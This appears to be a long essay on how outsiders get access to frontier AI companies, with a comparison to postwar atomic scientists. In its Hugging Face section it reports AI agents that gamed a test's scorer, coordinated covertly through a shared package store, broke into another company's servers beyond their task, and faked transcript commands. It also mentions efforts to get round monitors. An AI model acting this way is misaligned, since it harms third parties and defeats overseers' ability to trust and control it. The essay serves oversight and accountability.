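| Paid programming access | How often a fixed version fails a large set of tests | What the hidden reasoning contained |
| Open weights | How easily further training removes the safeguards | What the developer trained it on, unless published |
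| Unreleased model | What the supplied copy can do | That the company uses or releases the same model |
| Training records and incident logs | What happened, and whether training encouraged it | That the records are complete |

### Terms of use

Companies' terms of use commonly forbid customers from bypassing safeguards, even though a safety test may require it. In September 2024, Ars Technica reported that OpenAI had emailed warnings to people who tried to make its o1 model reveal its raw reasoning. At least one recipient ran a programme that pays people for finding security flaws in AI. A researcher who loses her account during an experiment may be unable to finish it.

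In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises to people who test models in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find: not to sue them and not to close their accounts. The second promise is harder to keep because a researcher's attempt to get bomb-making instructions looks the same as a criminal's. The paper therefore suggests letting universities or other trusted bodies vouch for researchers, and giving suspended users a proper appeal.

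American law only partly protects researchers. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main computer crime law, but companies can still sue them or close their accounts. In 2024 researchers asked for an exemption from the copyright rule against breaking digital locks. The US Copyright Office recommended against it, largely because the researchers' difficulties came from account bans and terms of use, which an exemption would not have changed.

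### Public computers and company gifts

Even open weights are of little use to someone without chips to run them. In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation began a pilot programme that lends researchers computing time. The programme depends partly on the industry: Nvidia pledged contributions worth $30 million, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. Britain's largest public AI machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. If each counts as one H100, that is about 0.03% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, most of which companies own. Isambard-AI is large enough to test many open models but too small to repeat a frontier company's largest training runs. California's SB 53 also set up a group to plan a public cluster called CalCompute, and the group's report is due by January 2027.

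Companies also give money and credits to universities directly. In March 2025 OpenAI announced $50 million in grants, computing funds and model access for a group of 15 research institutions. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, examined AI professors at four leading North American universities and found that more than half of those whose funding could be traced had received money from large technology companies. The study is old and its sample is small. Such ties do not prove that anyone changed a conclusion, but they mean that many professors who could criticise a company might also need to apply to it for a grant.

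A joint post ties a professor more closely to a company, because the company pays part of her income. A professor who spends two days a week at a frontier company may know far more about current models than her colleagues do, but she usually has to keep the company's secrets.

### The Hugging Face attack

In early July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can break into a program through a specified flaw. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but some, usually those with tasks that turned out to be impossible, looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. On 11 July hundreds of agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, and one ran its own code on the company's servers.

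According to a timeline that the programmer Simon Willison made from OpenAI's conference talk, OpenAI discovered that it was responsible for the attack when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of it.

OpenAI then invited two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they received:

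- six days in OpenAI's offices, over three visits
- about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions, with raw chains of thought
- more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged
- detailed conversations with nine OpenAI researchers
- free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000

They took no payment. An academic could not have bought this much analysis with credits from OpenAI's standard programme for researchers, which has offered up to $1,000.

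The original plan was for two days. On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts for the third visit, including some they already had. They had thought "PHASEONE", a word in many messages, was a stage of a project, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

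### What the outside report added

OpenAI published a 37-page report on 26 August, the same day METR and Redwood published their 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identified the main model as an internal prototype that the company had not intended to release. The company attributed the agents' actions to attempts to complete cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). This explanation could be true, but it suited OpenAI, because misguided effort on a test sounds less alarming than malice.

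The outside investigators largely confirmed it. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked. They also found that agents had recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Over 90% of the 533 agents that were already well established on the message board joined the attack anyway. The investigators quoted some of this reasoning word for word, whereas OpenAI's report contains almost none, as *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* complains.

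OpenAI could have published all of this itself, but readers would have had to trust its account. The investigators could test whether OpenAI had given them a complete set of transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their transcripts had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. To hide an important agent, OpenAI would have had to remove its messages as well as its transcript. The check makes concealment less likely but does not rule it out, because OpenAI supplied both sets of records.

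The records were also open to tampering. Some agents had learned to make a transcript show one command while they ran another, and the investigators found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts. All the cases they found were small tests, but they could not rule out more skilful tampering, so even OpenAI's staff had to treat the records with some caution.

### What the investigators could not examine

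OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. This excluded the agents' use of similar message boards in training since May and their break-ins to more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI also excluded its safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs, so the outside report could not establish whether OpenAI should have prevented the attack or whether the repairs would work. METR had suggested a month earlier that a full investigation should trace such behaviour back to particular training runs, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

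The investigators also could not run the main model, which OpenAI had closed to its own researchers as well. They could read its transcripts but could not test how it would behave in other circumstances.

The investigators depended on OpenAI's technology even to read the evidence. A person would need about 150 hours to read a transcript of three million tokens, the word fragments that models process, and many transcripts were longer. So they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors, and one described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had misled them on purpose.

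OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, fewer than a third of those in the private version, and cut some details of how the main model was trained. The investigators wrote at the start of the report that the cuts had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They stood by their findings, but admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected their judgement during drafting and editing. Scientists who measured fallout in milk, by contrast, did not need to stay on good terms with bomb-makers to get more samples.

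### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Sam Altman said OpenAI's evaluators would have "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Such an evaluator could notice a problem that nobody had reported, whereas the Hugging Face investigators arrived after the damage was done and had seven agreed questions.

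Anthropic first named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for Faculty's work and already ran a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard that made Faculty a poor choice.

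On 15 October Anthropic announced much stronger terms for METR, which relies on donations. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can demand narrowly defined cuts to what METR publishes but cannot veto its findings, and METR may challenge the cuts in public. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment.

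METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the model's basic design). The lack of access to architecture could matter, because a model designed to do more of its reasoning without writing it down would be harder to monitor. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, can do only narrow reviews and needs permission to publish them.

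OpenAI moved more slowly. On 22 September it published principles for outside assessors, which include time for the company to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November it announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations would receive some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

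Each assessor has a limited task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for success. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

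Apollo's rules on talking to OpenAI staff, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, restrict both its conversations and what it can publish. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. If an engineer told Apollo that someone had turned off a monitoring system for a week, Apollo could not publish this unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo found independent proof. It could, however, tell readers that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

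Critics thought that OpenAI had fallen short of Altman's promise. In the NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz added that none of the projects would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI can often approve the members of each team. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the article's criticism. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

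Little work has been published yet by which to judge the new access. A list of METR's posts includes a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report. The review is dated 20 October, five days after Anthropic announced the new terms, so METR probably did most of the work under earlier ones. On 22 October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and had found several new weaknesses. Apollo's four months will run into 2027.

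### The UK AI Security Institute

Governments can also decide who sees a model. The UK's AI Security Institute is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, but it does so under voluntary agreements with mostly American companies. Early in September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first. The institute's director told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had received access, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

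Later that month the US government asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The American officials reasonably wanted to make sure the models were secure before sharing them, but the request left British experts waiting for another government's permission.

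The United States reversed the policy in October, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, when asked whether the access would last, he said that anyone "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how permanent that access was. The institute's staff do not work for an AI company, but a company or a foreign government can still stop them from learning about the next model.

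### How long the physicists' knowledge lasted

Physicists who left the bomb project after the war also lost access to its laboratories and records, but the physics they had learned by working on it stayed useful for years. A physicist who left Los Alamos at the end of 1945 still understood the basic design of America's bombs in 1949. An OpenAI researcher who resigned at the end of April 2026 would have left about a week before an agent first found that it could write to the shared package store, so by August she would have had no first-hand knowledge of the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face attack.

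Knowledge of the hydrogen bomb went out of date much faster. In October 1949 Oppenheimer's committee had good reason to doubt that the design then under study would work. Early in 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a much better one, which the government kept secret. A physicist without clearance who repeated the old doubts in 1952 would have been wrong and unable to find out why. That November the United States tested a device with the force of about ten million tons of TNT. The public learned the main idea behind it only in 1979, when the journalist Howard Morland published an account he pieced together without access to secret documents.

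Physicists outside the secret laboratories therefore stayed well informed about what nuclear weapons do, but not about what the laboratories would build next. Lapp could still work out the danger of fallout in 1955 because the effects of a hydrogen bomb test spread far beyond the test site. Most of what a company's internal models do leaves no trace outside its computers. The July attack was an exception because Hugging Face had its own records and cut the agents off on 13 July, a week before OpenAI collected the messages from the agents' board. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's systems, outsiders would have had to wait for the company or one of its employees to tell them.

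## Joint warnings by company employees

The atomic scientists began to lobby as a group while many of them still worked in Army laboratories. AI company employees have mostly relied on joint statements, the largest of which had more than 1,100 signatures on its first day in July 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed it. Companies rarely welcome a protest by their own staff, so the employees had either persuaded their employers or asked for very little.

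### The extinction statement of May 2023

The Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction was a single 22-word sentence that made no specific request. More than 350 people signed at first, including the heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Anthropic (Dario Amodei) and Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis). Members of their staff also signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google, and university professors such as Yoshua Bengio, who, like Hinton, was a pioneer of today's methods.

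The chief executives brought publicity, but they made the signatures harder to interpret. An employee who signs the same statement as her boss puts her job at little risk. The boss could sign and carry on as before, because the statement committed him to nothing. Readers who wanted only the opinions of people without a stake in AI had to pick those names out of the list themselves.

A joint paper can combine company and university researchers more usefully, because readers can examine its arguments. In September 2026, 22 authors from companies and universities published a paper on the pace of AI progress. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, some of the paper's tentative extrapolations showed AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028. Company authors can correct an academic's outdated picture of current models, and academics can refuse to put their names to weak claims.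 But an academic who has not seen a company's internal figures cannot vouch for them, even if her name on the paper makes readers think she can.

### The request in *Pacing the Frontier*

Employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on 28 July, the week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. They argued that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They said society might need more time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the means to slow all frontier AI development together. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for doing so.

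They did not list these tools, but Fortune (2026) reported that one need was a way to verify that a slowdown was happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time. It added that some experts have nuclear arms control in mind. The Pugwash scientists worked on a similar problem when they proposed sealed seismic stations to detect secret nuclear tests, though tremors are easier to detect from abroad than AI training runs.

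The employees asked the government to help prepare the means to slow AI development, but news reports often made the request sound stronger. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026), a CNN report, began by saying that staff had urged the government to slow development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks the letter won many of its signatures because it asked for preparation rather than a slowdown, used "pacing" instead of "pause", and did not explicitly mention extinction. A person could sign without believing that a slowdown was needed yet, or that AI might kill everyone.

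The published comments show a range of views. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking. Leo Gao of OpenAI, by contrast, compared the automation of AI research to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wanted the race to slow down.

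### Who signed, and how many

According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, Bloomberg first reported that the letter had circulated inside the companies before it came out. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it. It had 1,134 signatures at launch and 1,273 two days later, which Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) described as "verified". Willison later gave the total as 1,324. The public list shows each named signer's employer and often a job title, so colleagues could easily expose a false entry. It shows only the employer for anonymous signers, so outsiders have to trust the organisers.

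The best breakdown comes from GitHub user akrolsmir, who copied the list on the first day and counted 867 named and 267 anonymous signers (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

| Employer | Signers on 28 July | Share of all signers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

Anthropic had 5,300 employees by September, so its signers were about 10% of the workforce, or slightly more if the company was smaller in July. OpenAI's signers would have been as large a share only if it employed 3,300 people or fewer. A percentage would mean little for Google and Meta, because most of their staff don't work on frontier models.

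The tenth of Anthropic's workforce that signed is a far smaller share than the roughly 90% of the bomb project's research scientists who joined the associations behind the Federation. The comparison is slightly unfair, because many Anthropic employees do no research. Many of the signers do no research either, including a recruiter, salespeople and a content producer. The signatures of these non-researchers are evidence of opinion inside the companies, but they know less about automated research than two other signers, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer.

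Amodei signed too. This makes the letter an odd kind of employee protest, rather as if General Groves had joined the Federation.

### What the companies' approval means

Anthropic told CNN it was glad to see broad agreement on the need for tools to pace AI development, "including the ability to slow it". OpenAI said it agreed with potentially pacing development and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond.

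One can read these statements as a success for the employees. Sceptics, academics and opponents of local data centres had led the campaign to slow AI, but by July, as Axios observed, company co-founders and chief scientists were increasingly leading it. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the letter helped create "common knowledge". He meant that researchers who privately favour coordination may keep quiet because they think few others favour it. With a public list, they can see how many agree and know that everyone else can see it too. The companies' endorsements also gave employees a public commitment to quote if their managers later opposed a slowdown.

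But the companies gave up almost nothing by approving the letter. The signers asked only the government to act, and no company had to change its plans. Schulman said he would also like companies to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government, but the signers did not ask for this. A slowdown that bound every company could even help the current leaders stay ahead. OpenAI had also helped shape the wording, so it was partly endorsing its own text. According to The Next Web, some of the same companies had publicly supported open-weight models only days before, although Willison notes that Anthropic was not among them. Developers who have downloaded a model's weights can keep improving it whatever the original company does, which makes a general slowdown harder to enforce.

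In the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, employees asked their own companies for a substantial concession. It had thirteen signatures, and all four signatories still at OpenAI were anonymous. Attitudes changed considerably between 2024 and 2026, so the letters' wording cannot explain the whole difference in support. Hundreds of people will evidently still sign a letter their employer dislikes, since more than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive in April 2026 to refuse all classified military work, according to Kate Andrias's *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* (2026), a New York Times commentary that Channel NewsAsia republished.

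About a quarter of the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* stayed anonymous. Some may value their privacy, but others probably thought signing by name could hurt them, even though their managers' names were on the list. The letter also understated what some signers believed. Jacob Coxon, for example, signed it, and six weeks later he resigned from Anthropic and raised the possibility of a temporary ban on more capable models.

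The endorsements are weak evidence that the companies had changed their minds, because a company that intended to carry on as before could have issued the same statements. A promise to slow down under stated conditions would have been better evidence. Altman came closer to making one in September, when he told employees that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals.

### Why companies might have to listen

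AI researchers' bargaining power comes first from their scarcity. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that the most sought-after have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, along with favourable vesting schedules and considerable freedom to say what they think on X. An OpenAI investor told her that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers.

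Employees' threat to resign is much stronger when they make it together. Suppose 20 people know how to manage a company's largest training runs, the company needs at least 12 of them, and a replacement takes six months to learn the job. The work continues if one person resigns over safety, but if nine resign together, only 11 remain and the company cannot start another large run for months.

Employees also know things that the public and the government do not. They can use this knowledge without revealing secrets, because a change in their opinions is itself informative. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) relays a CNN report of 16 September on the leverage of frightened AI engineers. The report includes a post by Aidan Clark, OpenAI's vice-president of research, who wrote that for the first time he was asking himself whether things were moving too fast, and that he was not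 sure. New doubt like his arguably deserves more attention than another warning from someone who has worried for years.

The timing also helped employees, because Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and the resignation of well-known researchers would be awkward to explain to investors.

### What weakens their position

A company can replace a researcher who resigns, and the replacement is likely to worry less about safety, because the people who worry most are the least likely to apply. If this happens often enough, the company loses the people who would have argued for caution. In September, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, encouraged those who remained to consider "how to use your leverage in staying".

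Automation could make resignations even less effective. If AI agents did enough of the work that six people could manage the training runs in the earlier example, 15 of the 20 would have to resign to stop the runs. The employees would therefore lose power as the automation they warned about in July advanced.

Competition between companies is another obstacle, because each has reason to race even if all would prefer to slow down. Suppose two companies each choose between slowing down and racing. If both slow down, each gains 3 points, and if both race, each gains 1. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gets nothing. Each company gains one more point by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and end up with 1 point each instead of 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

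Governments could solve this problem by penalising companies that race. In principle, employees could do the same. If resignations would take more than one point from a racing company, slowing would become the better choice whatever its rival did. But employees at both companies would have to make this threat credible, and in reality there are more than two companies. When *Pacing the Frontier* launched, at least 98% of its signers worked for four American companies. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), which first appeared in The New York Times, noted that Chinese start-ups have also produced competitive models, and that companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed among themselves to slow down.

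### Organising after Coxon's resignation

Coxon's post of 8 September repeated what many of his colleagues at Anthropic had been telling one another. "Jacob took the group chat public," one of them wrote in a private chat. The Irish Times based its account on a dozen employees at several companies, who described encrypted chats and private dinners about how to raise the alarm. Six people said that some workers were urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed. Their appeal went well beyond the July letter because it asked the employers themselves to act.

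Besides Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks at Anthropic, more employees began to speak publicly under their own names. Julie Steele of OpenAI said companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would "kill us all". Hubinger, Steele and Kirsch had all signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

Some employees joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed. Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". If it lasts, it could give employees some of the support the Federation gave physicists by keeping people working on the problem between crises.

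A trade union would be more permanent, and its members could bargain with the employer. Google DeepMind's British staff decided to unionise in May 2026, partly because they worried about the company supplying AI to armed forces. Few of their American colleagues are likely to follow soon. Andrias puts union membership at 6% in the American private sector and 1.3% in professional and technical services. Tech workers are well paid and often identify with management. She argues that their belief in technology's benefits can also push them to organise, because they feel betrayed when a company uses their work for something they consider harmful.

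### David Robinson's essay

On 3 October, David Robinson published an essay in The Atlantic about why he had resigned from OpenAI. In his three and a half years there, he had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model releases. He had also helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework, which describes how OpenAI decides whether a model is too dangerous to release, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*.

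Robinson objected to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, finding its problems and then strengthening the safeguards. He thought this practice made periodic failures inevitable, and that the failures would grow more serious as models improved. He argued that AI companies should operate like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slower planning. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his two proposals. He wanted companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields, and new science to ensure, before anyone builds much more capable models, that they will behave safely when nobody is watching.

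Robinson knew how OpenAI assessed and described its models' risks, so he was well placed to judge whether the company was careful enough. He pointed to the Hugging Face attack and later incidents that OpenAI had already disclosed, which readers could look up. He acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but said he alone had decided to speak. OpenAI replied that it was improving its monitoring and working more with outside evaluators. According to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit*, the company also said that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

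In his essay, he also concluded, after years of helping to write OpenAI's safety rules, that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies. Because he had just resigned, he may have underrated what his remaining colleagues could do, but few people had a better chance to influence safety from inside the company.

### What companies did afterwards

Company leaders also called for a slowdown in the weeks after the letter. On 12 September Amodei wrote in an essay that companies must improve their models more slowly. Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed, and Hassabis also supported him. Altman had already raised the idea of pacing AI in a podcast on the day the letter came out, and he told reporters the next day that he had discussed it with White House officials.

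OpenAI also took practical steps. It announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and on 28 September it cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. That autumn it backed an Illinois transparency bill and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised.

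None of this shows that the letter caused the changes. The Hugging Face attack alarmed both employees and executives, so it could explain the support for the letter and much of what OpenAI did next. The cancelled release has a more specific explanation. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done badly in alignment tests and shown more deception.

Employees have a better claim to have influenced OpenAI's politics. Researchers and other staff told Curi that they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. They have reason to overstate their role, but a source close to the administration gave them even more credit, complaining that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. A White House official, however, called the company an incredible partner. OpenAI said that what it sees in its own technology ultimately drives its policies.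 Other sources told Curi that executives had adapted to a growing political backlash and wanted to shape rules they now considered inevitable.

Brockman's decision is the most plausible case of staff influence, because researchers had objected to that particular group. But an unpopular donation could have become a political burden even without the researchers' objections. Tracing any of these changes to the July letter would require internal records or an account from someone who took part in the decision.

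### The letter and the Federation

| | The Federation, 1945–46 | *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | About 90% of the bomb project's research scientists joined its founding associations | 1,134 signers at launch, including about 10% of Anthropic's staff |
| Funds | Little money; at first one room and one secretary | Signers pay no dues; two non-profits helped organise |
| Permanence | A Washington office and an organisation that still exists | A website and a list of names |
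| Demand | Civilian control at home, then international control | US support for developing ways to slow AI |
| Employer | Opposed a bill the War Department had drafted | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the request |
| Result | Civilian control within a year; no international agreement | Public support from executives; no agreed slowdown by early October |

The Federation's members risked more because they opposed the department that ran their laboratories. Their first task was simpler, because they could try to stop the May-Johnson bill by persuading Congress. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* need several governments and rival companies to cooperate. The signers' request is closer to international control of atomic energy, which the Federation failed to win.

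The biggest practical difference is that the atomic scientists kept lobbying after their first success, so they were able to help rewrite Vandenberg's amendment on the military board. If Congress took up the July letter and produced a weak bill, the letter's 1,324 signers would have no chairman to object for them and no procedure for deciding whether to accept a compromise. Encode AI campaigns for AI laws, but the signers do not choose its leaders.

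## Warnings by scientists outside the companies

In AI, the nearest equivalents to the university physicists are a few senior professors and the committees they lead. Most can speak without a frontier company's permission. But they usually learn about the companies' newest models from what others publish, and many rely on donors who made fortunes in technology.

### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton was 75 when he left Google in May 2023. The New York Times suggested that he had left so that he could criticise the company. He corrected this the same day, writing that he wanted to discuss AI's dangers without considering the effect on Google, and that Google had acted very responsibly.

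Hinton had changed his mind about how machine learning compares with human learning. Many copies of a model can each study different data and then pool what they have learned by sharing the changes to their weights. People can only explain things to one another, which is far slower. He had expected AI to overtake people in 30 to 50 years, but he now thought it might take 5 to 20.

Specialists can check what Geoffrey Hinton says about copies of an AI model sharing weights, but his forecasts are less certain. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals were still hiring radiologists a decade later. In December 2024 he told the BBC that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity within thirty years. Earlier that year he had said that his own estimate was above 50%, but that he lowered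 it because other people he knew thought the risk was smaller. His public figure therefore already accounts for their disagreement, and lowering it again for the same reason would count that disagreement twice.

Hinton is hard to punish for speaking because he is retired, won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, and shared in the $44 million that Google paid for his start-up. He was an early investor in Cohere, a Canadian company that trains language models, and said at a conference just after he left Google that he would keep that investment. Strict regulation of large models could reduce its value, so the investment gives him no reason to exaggerate the danger.

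His inside knowledge is now more than three years old and predates the agents that attacked Hugging Face. He can still read papers and talk to former students, many of whom work in the industry. He remains an authority on how neural networks learn, but he has no special knowledge of what companies' internal models have done recently.

### Yoshua Bengio and his donors

Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, stayed in academia. He is a professor at the Université de Montréal and founded Mila, the Quebec AI institute. He also co-founded Element AI, a start-up that the software company ServiceNow bought in 2020.

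In 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit research organisation of which he is co-president. It is trying to build what he calls "Scientist AI", a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals of its own. Such a system could supervise an agent by estimating the chance that an action, such as deleting a file or sending a message, would cause serious harm, and blocking the action if the chance was too high. LawZero will find it easier to raise money if people think ordinary agents are dangerous, so Bengio has an institutional interest in his warning. The atomic scientists had a similar interest when they argued for research funding.

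LawZero began with about $30 million from donors. They included the Estonian programmer Jaan Tallinn; Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt; and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, also contributed. It mostly distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz and Schmidt also invested. Open Philanthropy had promised OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was still a non-profit.

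Some of Bengio's funders have therefore also invested in companies he assesses. This is a weaker tie than equity, because Bengio's own income does not rise with Anthropic's share price. An Anthropic shareholder who funds work on restraining AI companies may also be acting against his own financial interest, though he might prefer rules that hurt Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic.

Donors can affect the debate without changing anyone's mind. Suppose that 50 of 100 independent researchers worry most about extinction and 50 about surveillance and lost jobs. If donors fund 30 of the first group and five of the second, a journalist who interviews only the funded researchers will find that 86% worry most about extinction. All 35 may be sincere, but the journalist will misjudge what the hundred think. Kevles described something similar among the physicists of the 1950s, who mostly shared their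 military sponsors' outlook.

### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments requested at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. More than 30 people, mostly from universities and research institutes, wrote the second edition, which came out in February (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Some worked at non-profits such as Epoch AI, which has received grants from Open Philanthropy.

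Governments take part through an advisory panel, which gives only technical feedback. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate its members. Companies can also comment, and the reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers decide which comments to accept, so a company can correct an error or argue against a conclusion, but it has no right to remove anything. By contrast, OpenAI could cut non-public information from the outside report on the Hugging Face attack.

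The British government has a larger role than the others. Its AI Security Institute supplies much of the secretariat, and Mila, which Bengio founded, supplies the rest. The writing team still had full discretion over the content.

The report often deals with disagreement by giving a range of possibilities. For example, it lists slower, steady and dramatically faster AI progress as plausible up to 2030. It also states that it does not necessarily represent the views of any individual involved, including Bengio, so readers cannot be sure which contributors would defend which claims. Its senior advisers included Hinton and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who thinks that fears of superintelligence are a poor basis for policy. Their involvement lends the report authority but does not show that they agree about the risk of extinction.

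### The United Nations panel

Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize, co-chair the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 from more than 2,600 applicants. They serve three-year terms in a personal capacity.

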